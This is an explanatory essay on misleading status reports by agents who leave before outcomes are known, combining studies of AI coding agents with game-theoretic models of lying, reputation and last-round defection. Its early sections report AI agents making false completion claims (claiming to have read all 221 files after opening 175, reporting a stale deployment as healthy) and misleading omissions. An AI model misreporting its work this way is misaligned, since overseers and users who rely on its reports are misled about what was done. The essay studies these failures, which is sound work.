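# Status misreporting by agents who will not be present when outcomes arrive

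## A report now, an outcome after the reporter has gone

Status misreporting means giving a false or misleading account of how far work has progressed, such as saying that a task is done when part of it is not, or that a system will work when nobody has established that it will. Sometimes the reporter leaves before anyone can see whether the account was true. This has long been a worry about people who are about to change jobs or retire, and it now also arises with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps and then report to a user.

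Suppose a company is about to release a new version of its payments service. It asks an AI agent to check all 221 files and advise on the release. The agent opens 175, writes that it has read them all and that the service is ready to ship, and its session ends. The company releases the new version, and a week later customers notice wrong balances on their statements. The balances are wrong because code in one of the 46 files the agent never opened adds up entries without checking whether money was coming in or going out.

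Most of this happened in a test, though the customers and the week's delay are invented. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted four defects in a payments service and asked AI agents for a one-page go/no-go call on releasing it. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files but told the user that it had read "all 221 modules", adding "not a sample". It missed the statement-balance defect, which was in a file it hadn't opened, but caught the other three, so a real company would have had grounds to hold the release.

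A chief executive who forecasts next year's earnings shortly before retiring is in a similar position, because someone else will be running the company when the results arrive. So is a player making the last move of a game, because the other player can't respond.

In economics, the agent does the work and reports on it, and the principal relies on the report. The agent's horizon is how far into the future consequences still affect the agent or influence its choices. Consequences can do one without the other. For example, a manager may care what happens to a firm after she leaves, even though none of it will affect her.

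### Completion claims and readiness claims

The agent in the payments case made two claims. "I have read every file" is a completion claim, a statement that work has been done. Somebody can in principle check that claim at once. "Ready to ship" is a readiness claim, a statement that something will work when needed, and only later events fully test it.

Checking a completion claim means comparing it with the log of what the agent did or with the state of the system. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Smyth and colleagues checked the claims about reading in a similar way. They counted a file as opened if a tool had shown the agent even one line unique to that file, and 46 files still failed this generous standard.

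Principals often don't check an agent's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations between developers and AI agents, describes developers who hand over a task and come back to a report without having followed the steps. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the health result belonged to an older revision and the old process was still running. Anyone who compared the revision numbers could have caught the error within minutes.

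Readiness is harder to check. Another agent in the same study rebuilt a plugin, tested its start-up in isolation against a mock client, and told the user that it "should start normally". The agent had really run the test, which took 19 milliseconds, but without the services the plugin would use in practice, and the plugin hung on the user's next try. The principal found out almost immediately because they could try the plugin under real conditions right away. With a payments service, the conditions that matter may be a month-end, a surge in traffic or an odd sequence of refunds, and a principal who wants to check before the agent leaves can only simulate them. A failed test would refute the claim that the service is ready, but passing shows only that it works under the conditions somebody thought to try.

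The delay also makes a readiness claim hard to judge in hindsight. Such a claim usually carries some uncertainty (the "should" in "should start normally"), so a single failure doesn't prove that the claim was unreasonable when the agent made it. By the time the failure arrives, other people have probably changed the system, which makes it harder to tell who is at fault. The principal therefore relies on the completion claims. "Ready to ship" is credible because "I have read every file" came with it, and a principal who cannot test the forecast can still check the agent's account of the work behind it.

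The boundary between completion claims and promises is not sharp. Yang and colleagues describe a database task that required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. The agent's tests passed and it announced "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes on any table whose key already spanned several columns. The announcement was worded as a completion claim, but it also implied a promise about tables that might not exist until later.

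### What an AI agent is, and how training shapes it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software that Anthropic calls a harness. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result as text. This repeats until the model writes its final report.

An instance is one run of a model. Many instances can run at once, and the model stays in use after any of them ends. Saying that "the agent" in the payments case has gone is therefore awkward, because the instance has ended but the model may be checking another company's files that afternoon.

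An instance relies on its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the tokens available to a model when it generates the next ones. The context window limits how much text the context can hold. On long jobs, the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary, and the agent then writes its report from that summary. Lack of room is a weak explanation for the results of the payments test, though, because the files came to about 100,000 tokens, a fifth of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models that Smyth and colleagues tested.

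A model learns much of its working behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the kinds of action found in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader, whose judgement becomes the reward, can be a program that runs tests, another model with a marking scheme, or a person. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward. Smyth and colleagues point out that developers often give a single reward at the end of a whole run, which puts the work and the closing report in the same episode. It then matters a great deal whether the grader looks at the work or only at the report.

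### Lies, omissions and honest mistakes

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying: making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a prisoner in a story by Sartre lies when he tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he believes the comrade is somewhere else, even though the comrade happens to be there. Someone who says a false thing and believes it has not lied. Nor has someone who stays silent or picks a true statement in order to mislead, though some philosophers would count those as lies.

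In the payments test, GPT-5.6-terra, a model from OpenAI, gave a report that was true but misleading. It opened 136 of the 221 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". A model can compile a file without seeing its contents, and the report never mentioned the 85 files that GPT-5.6-terra had not opened. Smyth and colleagues class this as an omission because the report leaves a gap in the work unmentioned without denying it. In another run, Claude Opus 5, the model that had falsely claimed to have read everything, opened 167 files and described its coverage fairly. It wrote that it had read about 100 files in full and searched the other 120 or so for particular faults. That review missed two defects, but its reader knew which files had only been searched.

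Was the false claim about 221 modules a lie? Smyth and colleagues deliberately don't ask. Their test is whether evidence in the agent's own context contradicts the report. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, put a similar idea into symbols. Let Φ be 1 for success at a goal *g* and 0 for failure, let *R* be the final report and τ the full record of the run. An agent deceives its user when

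Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*),

that is, when the report reads as a success and the record is a failure. Guo and colleagues call this deception, but nothing in the inequality mentions belief or intent, and an honest mistake would satisfy it just as well. "False completion claim" is a safer name for a completion claim that fails this sort of check. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for AI, brings belief back in. Its instructions to a judging model define a lie as a statement the assistant believes to be false when making it, and set aside sincere errors and evasions.

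Several kinds of evidence help to tell a lie from a mistake, though none is decisive. The first to consider is what the agent's context contained. A mistake is more plausible if the harness had replaced the list of opened files with a vague summary than if the list was still there.

The direction of the errors is also evidence about their cause. Slips of memory ought to fall both ways, with some agents reporting finished work as unfinished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. These numbers are small, and they don't rule out honest error, because an agent that fails to notice its own failures would also err only towards claiming completion. In one of the nine, a model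 vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run, which could be concealment or carelessness after a last edit.

Changing the situation gives better evidence of intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. To test an AI agent in a similar way, a researcher could tell it that someone will compare its report with the log, then check whether the report changes. The result would still be open to doubt, because Smith and colleagues also show that a prompt can alter what a model appears to believe. They thought written reasoning was a sound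 guide to intent in the models of late 2025, but did not expect that to hold indefinitely.

### Three ways of being absent

"The agent will be gone" can mean that the agent faces no consequences for the report, that nobody can question it later, or that it never learns from the result. A retired person and an ended AI session differ in all three respects.

Retirement removes the threat of dismissal, but a former chief executive may still face consequences through their reputation, legal exposure and shares. Cassell, Huang and Sanchez (2013), in *Forecasting without Consequence?*, found that retiring chief executives' final-year earnings forecasts were more optimistic than their earlier ones, and that the tendency was stronger where their equity incentives were higher. Cassell's explanation, quoted in Carrier Management (2014), was that an optimistic forecast lifts the share price in the year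 before they leave. On that account, they benefit from the forecast before leaving, while the consequences that would have restrained them come later or not at all. An instance of a model has no shares or pension, and the wrong balances cannot affect it once it has ended. They might affect the model if the developer uses the episode in later training, but whether that counts as a consequence for the agent is a harder question.

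An AI agent is often easier to question later than a retired manager, who can be hard to reach, forgetful or under legal advice. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* explains that its software automatically saves each session to disk, including every tool call and result, and that a user can return to it and ask a follow-up question. The payments company could reopen the session after a week and ask whether the agent had ever looked at the statement code. But if the software had condensed the conversation, Anthropic says, the resumed session would contain a summary in place of the messages it covered. Some systems avoid this problem by keeping a log outside the context window, from which a model can fetch earlier events, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes. Users also sometimes delete sessions or never think to reopen them.

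The retired executive can read in the newspaper that the forecast was wrong and learn from it, but may never make another forecast. The AI model has many more reviews to do, but by default it is not told how the earlier ones turned out. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote of agents that work across many sessions that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers are adding exceptions, such as files in which an agent keeps notes between sessions and a process that Anthropic calls "dreaming", which is meant to organise memory and correct mistakes. Somebody still has to add the news about the balances to those notes.

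### Reason and cause

A short horizon may give an agent a reason to misreport, but that reason may not explain the misreporting people actually observe. Whether the agent has such a reason depends on what it gains from the false report, how likely and how soon discovery is, and whether the consequences would still reach it. A departing executive may have good reason to shade a last forecast and still give an honest one. An AI agent may falsely claim to have read 221 files because its training rewarded reports that sounded complete, in which case it would make the same claim with a month of work still ahead of it. Smyth and colleagues suggest roughly this kind of explanation.

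An AI agent can behave differently as it nears the end of its run. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this. But this finding is about when the model stopped working, and an agent can stop early and still report that the work is unfinished. To learn whether an approaching end also changes what agents report, researchers would have to vary how much time an agent has left while keeping the task and the checking the same.

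## When a false report pays

A small model shows when an agent has a reason to misreport. An agent has reached its deadline with the work unfinished. It can admit this, or it can report that the work is done. Which option pays better depends on:

- *h*, what the agent gets for admitting that the work is unfinished;
- *B*, what it gets, at once, if the principal accepts "done";
- *q*, the chance that the principal checks before the agent leaves (a check always finds the gap, and the agent then gets no *B*);
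- *F*, what the agent loses if a check catches it;
- *s*, the chance that the agent is still present when the outcome arrives;
- *L*, what it loses in that case;
- *c*, the cost of lying itself, such as guilt.

A false report pays if

(1 − *q*)(*B* − *sL*) − *qF* − *c* > *h*.

If *B* = 10, *h* = 4, *F* = 5, *L* = 10 and *c* = 0, and the principal checks one report in five (*q* = 0.2), the left side is 7 − 8*s*. An agent certain to be gone expects 7 from lying and 4 from honesty, while an agent certain to stay expects to lose 1 by lying. Lying has the higher expected payoff when *s* is below 0.375.

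Even an agent who will certainly be gone may do better to tell the truth. At *s* = 0 the left side is 10 − 15*q*, which falls to 4 when *q* reaches 0.4, so honesty wins once the principal checks more than two reports in five. The more likely the agent is to stay, the fewer checks the principal needs:

| Chance that the agent is still present | Share of reports the principal must check |
|---|---|
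| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 60% or more | none |

When *q* is high, as it can be for a completion claim, the agent's departure needn't matter much. But *q* is low for a readiness claim, so the principal has to rely on the agent still being around.

"Being around" is shorthand for the consequences reaching the agent. A retired executive may still have an *s* above zero. Someone who stays may have a low *s*, because unfinished work doesn't always fail and people can't always trace a failure to its source. If there is only a 50% chance that the gap causes a failure that somebody traces to the agent, the expected loss halves, and lying at *q* = 0.2 is worthwhile for anyone with less than a 75% chance of staying.

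An agent's aversion to lying, *c*, can keep the agent honest when nothing else does. Eilat and Neeman (2023) point to an extensive experimental literature showing that people are averse to lying. When one report in five is checked, a departing agent gains 3 by lying, so a *c* above 3 prevents it. *c* is probably lower for omissions, which are also harder to punish. If a principal who finds an omission can only withhold *B*, then *F* is zero, and deterring a departing agent requires checking 60% of reports instead of 40%.

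The principal could also pay more for honest admissions. Raising *h* from 4 to 7 removes the departing agent's gain from lying at *q* = 0.2. But an agent who can collect 7 for unfinished work has less reason to finish it. If finishing takes effort worth 4, the agent nets 6 from completing the job and would do better to stop early and truthfully report it.

### When the reward also comes late

The model so far has the principal paying *B* as soon as it accepts the report. Suppose instead that the principal pays *B* only when the outcome arrives, and only to an agent who is still there. A false report then pays if

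(1 − *q*)*s*(*B* − *L*) − *qF* − *c* > *h*.

At *s* = 0 the left side is −*qF* − *c*, which is never above zero, so an agent who will be gone gains nothing by lying, even if nobody checks anything. If *h* also comes late, the departing agent gets nothing either way, and any chance of a penalty or any dislike of lying makes telling the truth the better choice.

Late payment can even make an agent who is leaving more honest than one who is staying. Suppose the principal pays *B* to everyone who is still there, whatever the outcome, and the penalty for a bad outcome is a mild *L* = 2. With *h* = 4 paid at once and the other numbers as before, lying is worthwhile only for agents with more than a 78% chance of staying, because they are the ones who expect to collect *B*.

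A reporter's absence gives them a reason to lie if the reward comes early and the penalty late, as in Cassell's account of retiring chief executives. A contractor whose whole fee depends on the system running properly for its first month has no such reason, which is the idea behind deferred pay. For an AI agent, the nearest thing to *B* is whatever its training rewarded.

### What "done" is worth to the principal

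The value of a false report also depends on whether the principal believes it. Suppose that 70% of agents finish their tasks and all of them say so. Let *x* be the share of the other agents who also claim to have finished. A principal who hears "done" and knows *x* should believe it with probability

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*x*).

| Share of unfinished agents who say "done" | Chance that "done" is true |
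|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 100% | 70% |

In the last row everybody says "done", so the report carries no information and the principal is back to the 70% it would have assumed without one. A principal that knows everybody says "done" isn't deceived either. Eilat and Neeman make the general point that a receiver who does not believe the sender cannot be deceived. Principals get hurt when they treat a report from the last row as if it came from the first.

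Suppose the principal gains 1 from accepting finished work and loses 3 from accepting unfinished work. It should then accept an unchecked "done" only if the chance that it is true is at least 75%, which holds as long as no more than 78% of unfinished agents lie. If more lied, the principal would reject unchecked reports and lying would no longer benefit the agents. If fewer lied, the principal would accept every unchecked report, and with *s* = 0 and *q* = 0.2 every unfinished agent would do better to lie. In the only stable outcome, 78% of unfinished agents lie and the principal accepts 62.5% of unchecked reports, which makes lying worth 4 to an agent, the same as admitting. The principal then also rejects 30% of the work that agents did finish.

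A principal who can choose how often to check does better than that. Suppose a check costs 0.3. With *s* = 0, the principal checks 40% of reports in equilibrium, and 26% of unfinished agents lie. If nobody lied, checks would not be worth their cost, so the principal would make fewer of them and agents would again gain by lying. Lowering the cost of a check to 0.1 reduces the share of unfinished agents who lie to 8%. Raising the penalty *F* from 5 to 20 lets the principal check half as often but doesn't change the share who lie, because that share depends on when a check is worth its cost to the principal. A principal who could commit in advance to checking 41% of reports would stop all lying, but would keep paying for checks that never found any.

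### Cheap talk

Without checks, penalties or any other direct downside to lying, a status report is what economists call cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a game theory course at MIT, defines this as communication in which the message itself has no effect on anyone's payoff. It matters only through what the listener does after hearing it. There is always an uninformative equilibrium, in which the speaker's words don't depend on the truth, the listener ignores them, and neither gains by changing their own behaviour alone. If the speaker always wants the listener to say yes rather than no, every equilibrium is uninformative. This applies to an agent who wants the work accepted whatever its state and reports to a principal who can only accept or refuse.

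A report can carry some information when the sender and receiver want similar things. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report of it. For example, the sender could be an agent telling a principal what share of a job is complete, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The principal wants an accurate estimate, while the agent wants the principal's estimate to be ten percentage points too high. For both, an estimate twice as far from the one they want is more than twice as bad.

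Full honesty cannot last here. If the principal took every report at face value, an agent who was 50% done would say 60%. The principal would learn to subtract ten, the agent would add more, and the numbers would stop meaning anything. Sobel and Crawford showed that what survives is always coarse: the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Their theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired it.)

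The ranges follow from a rule that Wolitzky derives. An agent exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, and from this it follows that

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4 × bias.

With a bias of ten points, there are at most two ranges, and the boundary is at 30%. The principal takes "under 30%" to mean 15% and "over 30%" to mean 65%. An agent at exactly 30% would like the principal to believe 40%, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. An agent at 20% would like the principal to believe 30%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it honestly sends the lower message. With a bias of five points, there can be three ranges, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. Once the bias reaches 25 points, no message is informative.

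The top range is always the widest. An agent can credibly say that it is badly behind, because no agent that was further along would want to say so, but it can't credibly distinguish 70% from finished, which is usually what a principal deciding on a release needs to know. The model fits the top of the scale awkwardly, since an agent that has finished doesn't want credit for 110%. But an agent at 90% would still copy whatever the finished agent said, so the principal still couldn't tell them apart.

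Work that comes in large indivisible steps is easier to report honestly. Suppose a job can only be 0, 25, 50 or 75% complete at the time of the report, and the agent wants the reader to believe it is ten points further along than it is. The smallest possible exaggeration is 25 points, which overshoots the belief the agent wants by 15 points, while the truth falls short by only ten, so the agent tells the truth. Wolitzky's own example uses the same four steps with a bias of nearly 19 points. There, an agent that has done nothing claims to be a quarter finished, because that gets closer to the belief it wants than the truth does. He also notes that an agent with a small bias reports honestly only because it cannot shade the truth "just a bit".

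*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, an extreme case, with models in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie because the information is verifiable. A completion claim with the full log attached is close to the verifiable case, and a principal who knows that the agent could have attached the log can draw conclusions when it doesn't. "It should be fine in production" is close to cheap talk unless the agent has something to lose by being wrong.

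### Earning trust and spending it

An agent who reports many times has the principal's trust to lose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a party who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and they benefit from building that reputation. Sobel also describes when they benefit from exploiting it, so a run of true reports may come from an honest agent or from a dishonest one who is waiting to exploit the principal's trust.

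Suppose a principal thinks an agent is equally likely to be always truthful or an opportunist who lies on half of its jobs. One true report raises the principal's confidence that the agent is truthful to 67%, two raise it to 80%, and three to 89%. An opportunist who has told the truth three times can therefore get away with a lie that the principal would have doubted at the start. Once the lie is discovered, the principal knows the agent is an opportunist, so this works only once. The opportunist does best to save the lie for a job where a lot is at stake, or for the last job, when it no longer needs the principal's trust.

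But the principal's confidence rises only because the opportunist might have lied earlier and didn't. If every opportunist told the truth on three jobs and lied on the fourth, a principal who knew this would still be only 50% confident after three true reports. So the plan works only if the opportunist is unpredictable or the principal doesn't expect the trick.

Whether a false report pays also depends on the length of the principal's memory. In *Lecture 9*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a later model in which customers can see only a firm's recent conduct. The firm behaves well until its last abuse drops out of the record, then exploits its customers again, and the cycle repeats. A clean recent record is therefore a warning in such a market, because that is when the firm cheats. According to Wolitzky, Sobel's 1985 model had somewhat similar dynamics.

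Suppose being trusted is worth 2 per job, a lie gains 6 (the difference between *B* and *h*, with no checks), and the principal discovers the lie before the next job and never trusts the agent again. With ten jobs to come, an agent who lies gains 6 but loses 20 in future trust. With two to come, it loses only 4, so it is better off lying. Trust therefore seems to keep the agent honest until the last three jobs.

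The principal can do this calculation too. If it knows which jobs are the last three, it won't trust the agent on them. The agent then has no later trust to lose by lying on the job just before them, so it would lie on that one too, and the principal shouldn't trust it there either.

### Counting back from a known last round

This reasoning is called backward induction, which means solving a game from its last round back to its first. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two contractors agree to do a job for each other every month for ten months. Each reports "done" at the end of the month and only afterwards discovers whether the other's report was true. If both do the work, each gains 3. If both skip it, each gains 1. If only one skips it, that contractor gains 5 and the other gets nothing.

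In month ten, a contractor who skips gets 5 instead of 3 if the other works, and 1 instead of 0 if the other skips. There is no later month in which to retaliate, so both skip. In month nine, both know that they will skip in month ten whatever they do now, and skipping gives more this month, so both skip. The same argument applies to month eight, and so on back to the first. Each contractor ends up with 10 instead of the 30 they would have earned if both had worked honestly.

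The number of months makes no difference as long as it is finite and both contractors know it. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, called this result disturbing because people in a very large number of experiments had commonly cooperated for at least some time. People do seem to move toward the theory's prediction, since Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the first defection came earlier as players gained experience.

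In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten used the same argument against threats. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) describes his game, in which a chain store has a monopoly in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the chain keeps a good profit. If the rival enters, the chain can either accept it, so that the rival gains, say, 0.5 and the chain gets 0, or start a price war, in which the rival loses 0.5 and the chain loses 1.

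In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it won't fight and the rival enters. In the second-to-last town, a price war costs money and can't change what happens in the last, so the chain doesn't fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the chain never fights. People call this the chain-store paradox because hardly anyone believes it. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Wolitzky asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do after the chain has fought each of the first 100. By backward induction it should enter, even though the same reasoning wrongly predicted that the chain wouldn't fight any of the first 100.

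A company that hires twenty contractors one after another, each of whom reports once and leaves, is in much the same position as the chain store. Only the company has a reputation to protect. It may want to investigate a suspicious report even if doing so costs more than it recovers, so that the next contractor hears about it. If everyone knows which contractor is last, Selten's argument applies and the threat of investigation is no longer credible. Even a credible threat deters little unless the penalty can be imposed before a contractor's final payment or still enforced afterwards.

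### A slight doubt about the other player

Kreps and Wilson answered the paradox by supposing that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars, or has costs that make them profitable. A chain that loses from price wars then has a reason to fight anyway, because the first time it gives way, every later rival will know that fighting hurts it.

In their example, rivals put the chance that the chain is naturally aggressive at one in ten, with the payoffs above. If there are twenty towns, rivals stay out of the first seventeen and first enter in the eighteenth. An ordinary chain fights that entry with probability one third, so the overall chance of a fight, including the one-in-ten chance of an aggressive chain, is 40%. The rival therefore expects to gain 0.1 by entering. If the chain fights, the next rival's estimate that it is aggressive rises from 10% to 25%. In the last town,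 an ordinary chain always gives way.

If the doubt is smaller than ten per cent, the threat can still work, but rivals enter or may enter in more of the last towns. With these payoffs, each halving of the doubt adds one such town. Making the game longer does not add any, so in a long enough game the threat works in almost every town.

Kreps and colleagues applied the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, one contractor thinks there is a small chance *d* that the other plays tit-for-tat, working in the first month and then copying what the other side did the month before. A contractor who isn't committed to tit-for-tat has good reason to act as if it were. If it skips a month after the other has worked, it reveals that it isn't committed, and by backward induction both then skip every month until the end.

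The doubtful contractor also has good reason to try cooperating. It can work every month until the other one skips, then skip for the rest of the game. If the other plays tit-for-tat, this earns 2 more per month than mutual skipping. If not, the contractor loses at most 1, from one month of working for nothing. With a 10% chance that the other plays tit-for-tat and *n* months left, the expected gain is at least 0.2*n* − 1, so cooperating is worth trying when more than five months remain.

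Kreps and colleagues use steps like these to prove that the number of months in which anyone skips has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. For the contractors' payoffs, their formula rules out skipping while more than 6/*d* + 3 months remain, provided the players are not in an equilibrium that both could improve on. With a doubt of 10%, the contractors would cooperate until at most 63 months remain, which in a thousand-month game means at least the first 937.

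Over ten months, though, the limit guarantees nothing. Kreps and colleagues say their limits are loose. In one example, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds when it should occur only in the last one. Still, their theorem is about long games, and an agent with two reports left has little reason to build a reputation.

The kind of doubt matters as well as the amount. Suppose the contractors' only doubt is whether the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. If just one of them has this doubt, and everyone knows that the doubter has ordinary motives, both skip throughout. If both have it, cooperation until the last few months is possible but not guaranteed, because each must also expect the other to cooperate. Wolitzky adds that a small chance that the chain store *never* fights would change nothing in Selten's game. He also cites a 1986 result showing that theorists who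 are free to choose the doubt can support almost any outcome that is better for both players than permanent defection. The theory therefore explains well how cooperation can survive a known end, but it predicts poorly unless somebody knows what the players suspect about each other.

Kreps and colleagues also found that the doubt needn't be real. Suppose one contractor is not a tit-for-tat player and the other knows it, but the first isn't sure that the other knows. The first still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the other, who pretends to be deceived because both then earn more. Similarly, a manager who sees through a cheerful status report may accept it without comment, because challenging it would end an arrangement that still suits both the manager and the person reporting.

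### When nobody knows which round is last

Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, observes that the rules of a repeated game stay the same each round, and only the history and how near the end is change. If nobody knows when the game will end, backward induction has no known last round to start from.

Suppose that after every month there is a chance *w* that the two contractors will work together for another one. Each follows a strict rule: work until the other skips, then skip forever. Game theorists call this the grim trigger, and *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, lists it among the strategies for games without a fixed end. Write *T* for the gain from skipping while the other works, *R* for the reward when both work, and *P* for the payoff when both skip. Working forever is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) on average. Skipping now brings *T*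 once and *P* in every later month, which is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Working is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

For the contractors this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. They can sustain honest work if there is at least an even chance of another month. An even chance means an average of one more month after the current one. If skipping while the other works paid 9 instead of 5, they would need a 75% chance. These are the minimum odds for cooperation to be possible, and people seem to want better ones. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2012) reports that laboratory subjects start to cooperate predictably only well above the grim-trigger threshold.

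The earlier agent, who could gain 6 by lying and for whom trust was worth 2 per job, needs a 75% chance of another job after each one, or an average of three more jobs. If it knew that exactly three more were coming, or exactly thirty, and the principal knew it too, the trust would unravel. So a principal who wants honest reports can do more harm by telling a contractor the exact date of the last job than by keeping the contract short. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Common knowledge requires that both players know the number, that both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

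All this assumes that the same two parties keep meeting, or at least that somebody remembers what happened. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which no pair meets twice. In each round, one player can give up something so that another gains more. If the players know which round is the last, everyone refuses to give from the start. The same happens with no last round if only the two players involved see what happened, because refusing then has no later consequences for the refuser. When everyone can see the record, giving can survive if the weight players put on the next round, relative to the current one, is at least the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. This is the threshold above, applied to this game. Giving can also survive without full records if recipients truthfully tell the others what the giver did.

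An agent that serves a different principal every time is in much the same position. It may have thousands of jobs ahead, but they give it no reason to be honest today unless the next principal can find out about today's report and will act on it.

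## What people do in the last round

Most people who play a two-player game in the laboratory, knowing when it will end, cooperate at first and stop shortly before the end, although backward induction implies that they should never cooperate.

Reinhard Selten, who devised the chain-store game, saw this happen at the University of Bielefeld. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students play 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each, changing opponents after each game. In each round, two cooperators earned 60 pfennigs each and two defectors earned 10 each. If only one player cooperated, that player lost 50 pfennigs and the other gained 145.

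Only 18% of the first five games followed what later became the standard pattern, in which both players cooperate for at least the first four rounds and, once either has defected, both defect until the end. Of the last five games, 96% followed it.

Players also planned to defect earlier as they gained experience. On average, they meant to defect first in round 9.2 of the thirteenth game and in round 7.4 of the twenty-fifth. These figures are partly guesswork, because in about a third of cases the opponent defected first and Selten and Stoecker had to infer the player's intention from written reasons, stated expectations and earlier behaviour. They also left open whether cooperation would have disappeared after enough games or settled at some level. By the end, the average intended round was 5.5 in one group of six students and still 9.0 in another.

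Selten and Stoecker explained the drift with a simple learning rule. A player whose opponent defected first may try defecting one round earlier next time. A player who defected first may wonder whether the opponent would have kept cooperating longer, and wait one more round next time. The students broke this rule 21 times out of 585 chances.

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the other main explanation, that players cooperate because they are slightly unsure whom they are facing. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the four versions of this 1993 experiment. In the basic version, 14 people played twenty games of ten rounds. Between the first game and the last, cooperation rose from 36% to 86% in the opening round and fell from 14% to zero in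 the final round. In the second version, each player had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and people cooperated more. In the third, that chance was one in a thousand, which made no significant difference. In the fourth, players changed partners after every round, and by the end fewer than 30% cooperated.

People respond to what they believe about the other player, as Kreps and colleagues said they should. But the theory fits beginners badly. Selten and Stoecker pointed out that it predicts the pattern of experienced players from the first game, whereas real players have to learn to cooperate and only later discover the advantage of defecting early. The two experiments also had conflicting results. In Andreoni and Miller's basic version, players first defected later as they gained experience, with the average moving from round 1.5 to round 5.5.

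### Threshold strategies

Embrey and colleagues resolved the conflict by reanalysing data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects in all, and running a new one at New York University. They found that players learn two things at once, which push the average in opposite directions.

People first learn to follow a threshold strategy. A player with a threshold of round 8 cooperates through round 7 and defects from round 8 on, but switches to defecting for the rest of the game if either player defects sooner. Someone who always defects has a threshold of round 1, and someone who never defects first has a threshold beyond the last round.

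Beginners are less consistent. They defect in round 2, go back to cooperating, and defect again. In the earlier experiments, 52% of play in the first game fitted some threshold strategy, compared with 79% in the last. Suppose a player plans to cooperate until round 5 but at first often defects sooner by mistake. As the mistakes stop, the first defection comes later on average, even though the player's plan is no more cooperative.

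Second, they learn to defect before the other player does. If one player plans to start defecting in round 8, the other does best to start in round 7, the best reply to that is to start in round 6, and so on. Players work through this backward induction slowly, as they gain experience. In one version of the new experiment, among pairs with no defection in the first round, the most common point of first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

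The new experiment also varied the payoffs and the number of rounds. Two cooperators always earned 51 points each, and two defectors 39 each. In the easy game, a lone defector earned 63 and the other player 22. In the hard game, they earned 87 and 5. Each subject played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds.

How confident must a player be in the other to start by cooperating? Suppose the other player either always defects or follows the grim trigger. Let *H* be the number of rounds, *g* the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and *l* the loss from cooperating with a defector, both as multiples of what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection. Cooperating at the start is then worthwhile for a player who puts the chance of meeting a grim-trigger player at no less than

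*l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*).

In the easy game, mutual cooperation adds 12 points, so *g* is 12/12, or 1, and *l* is 17/12, or about 1.4. Over eight rounds, the required chance is 19%. The table shows these chances alongside what people did in games 16 to 30.

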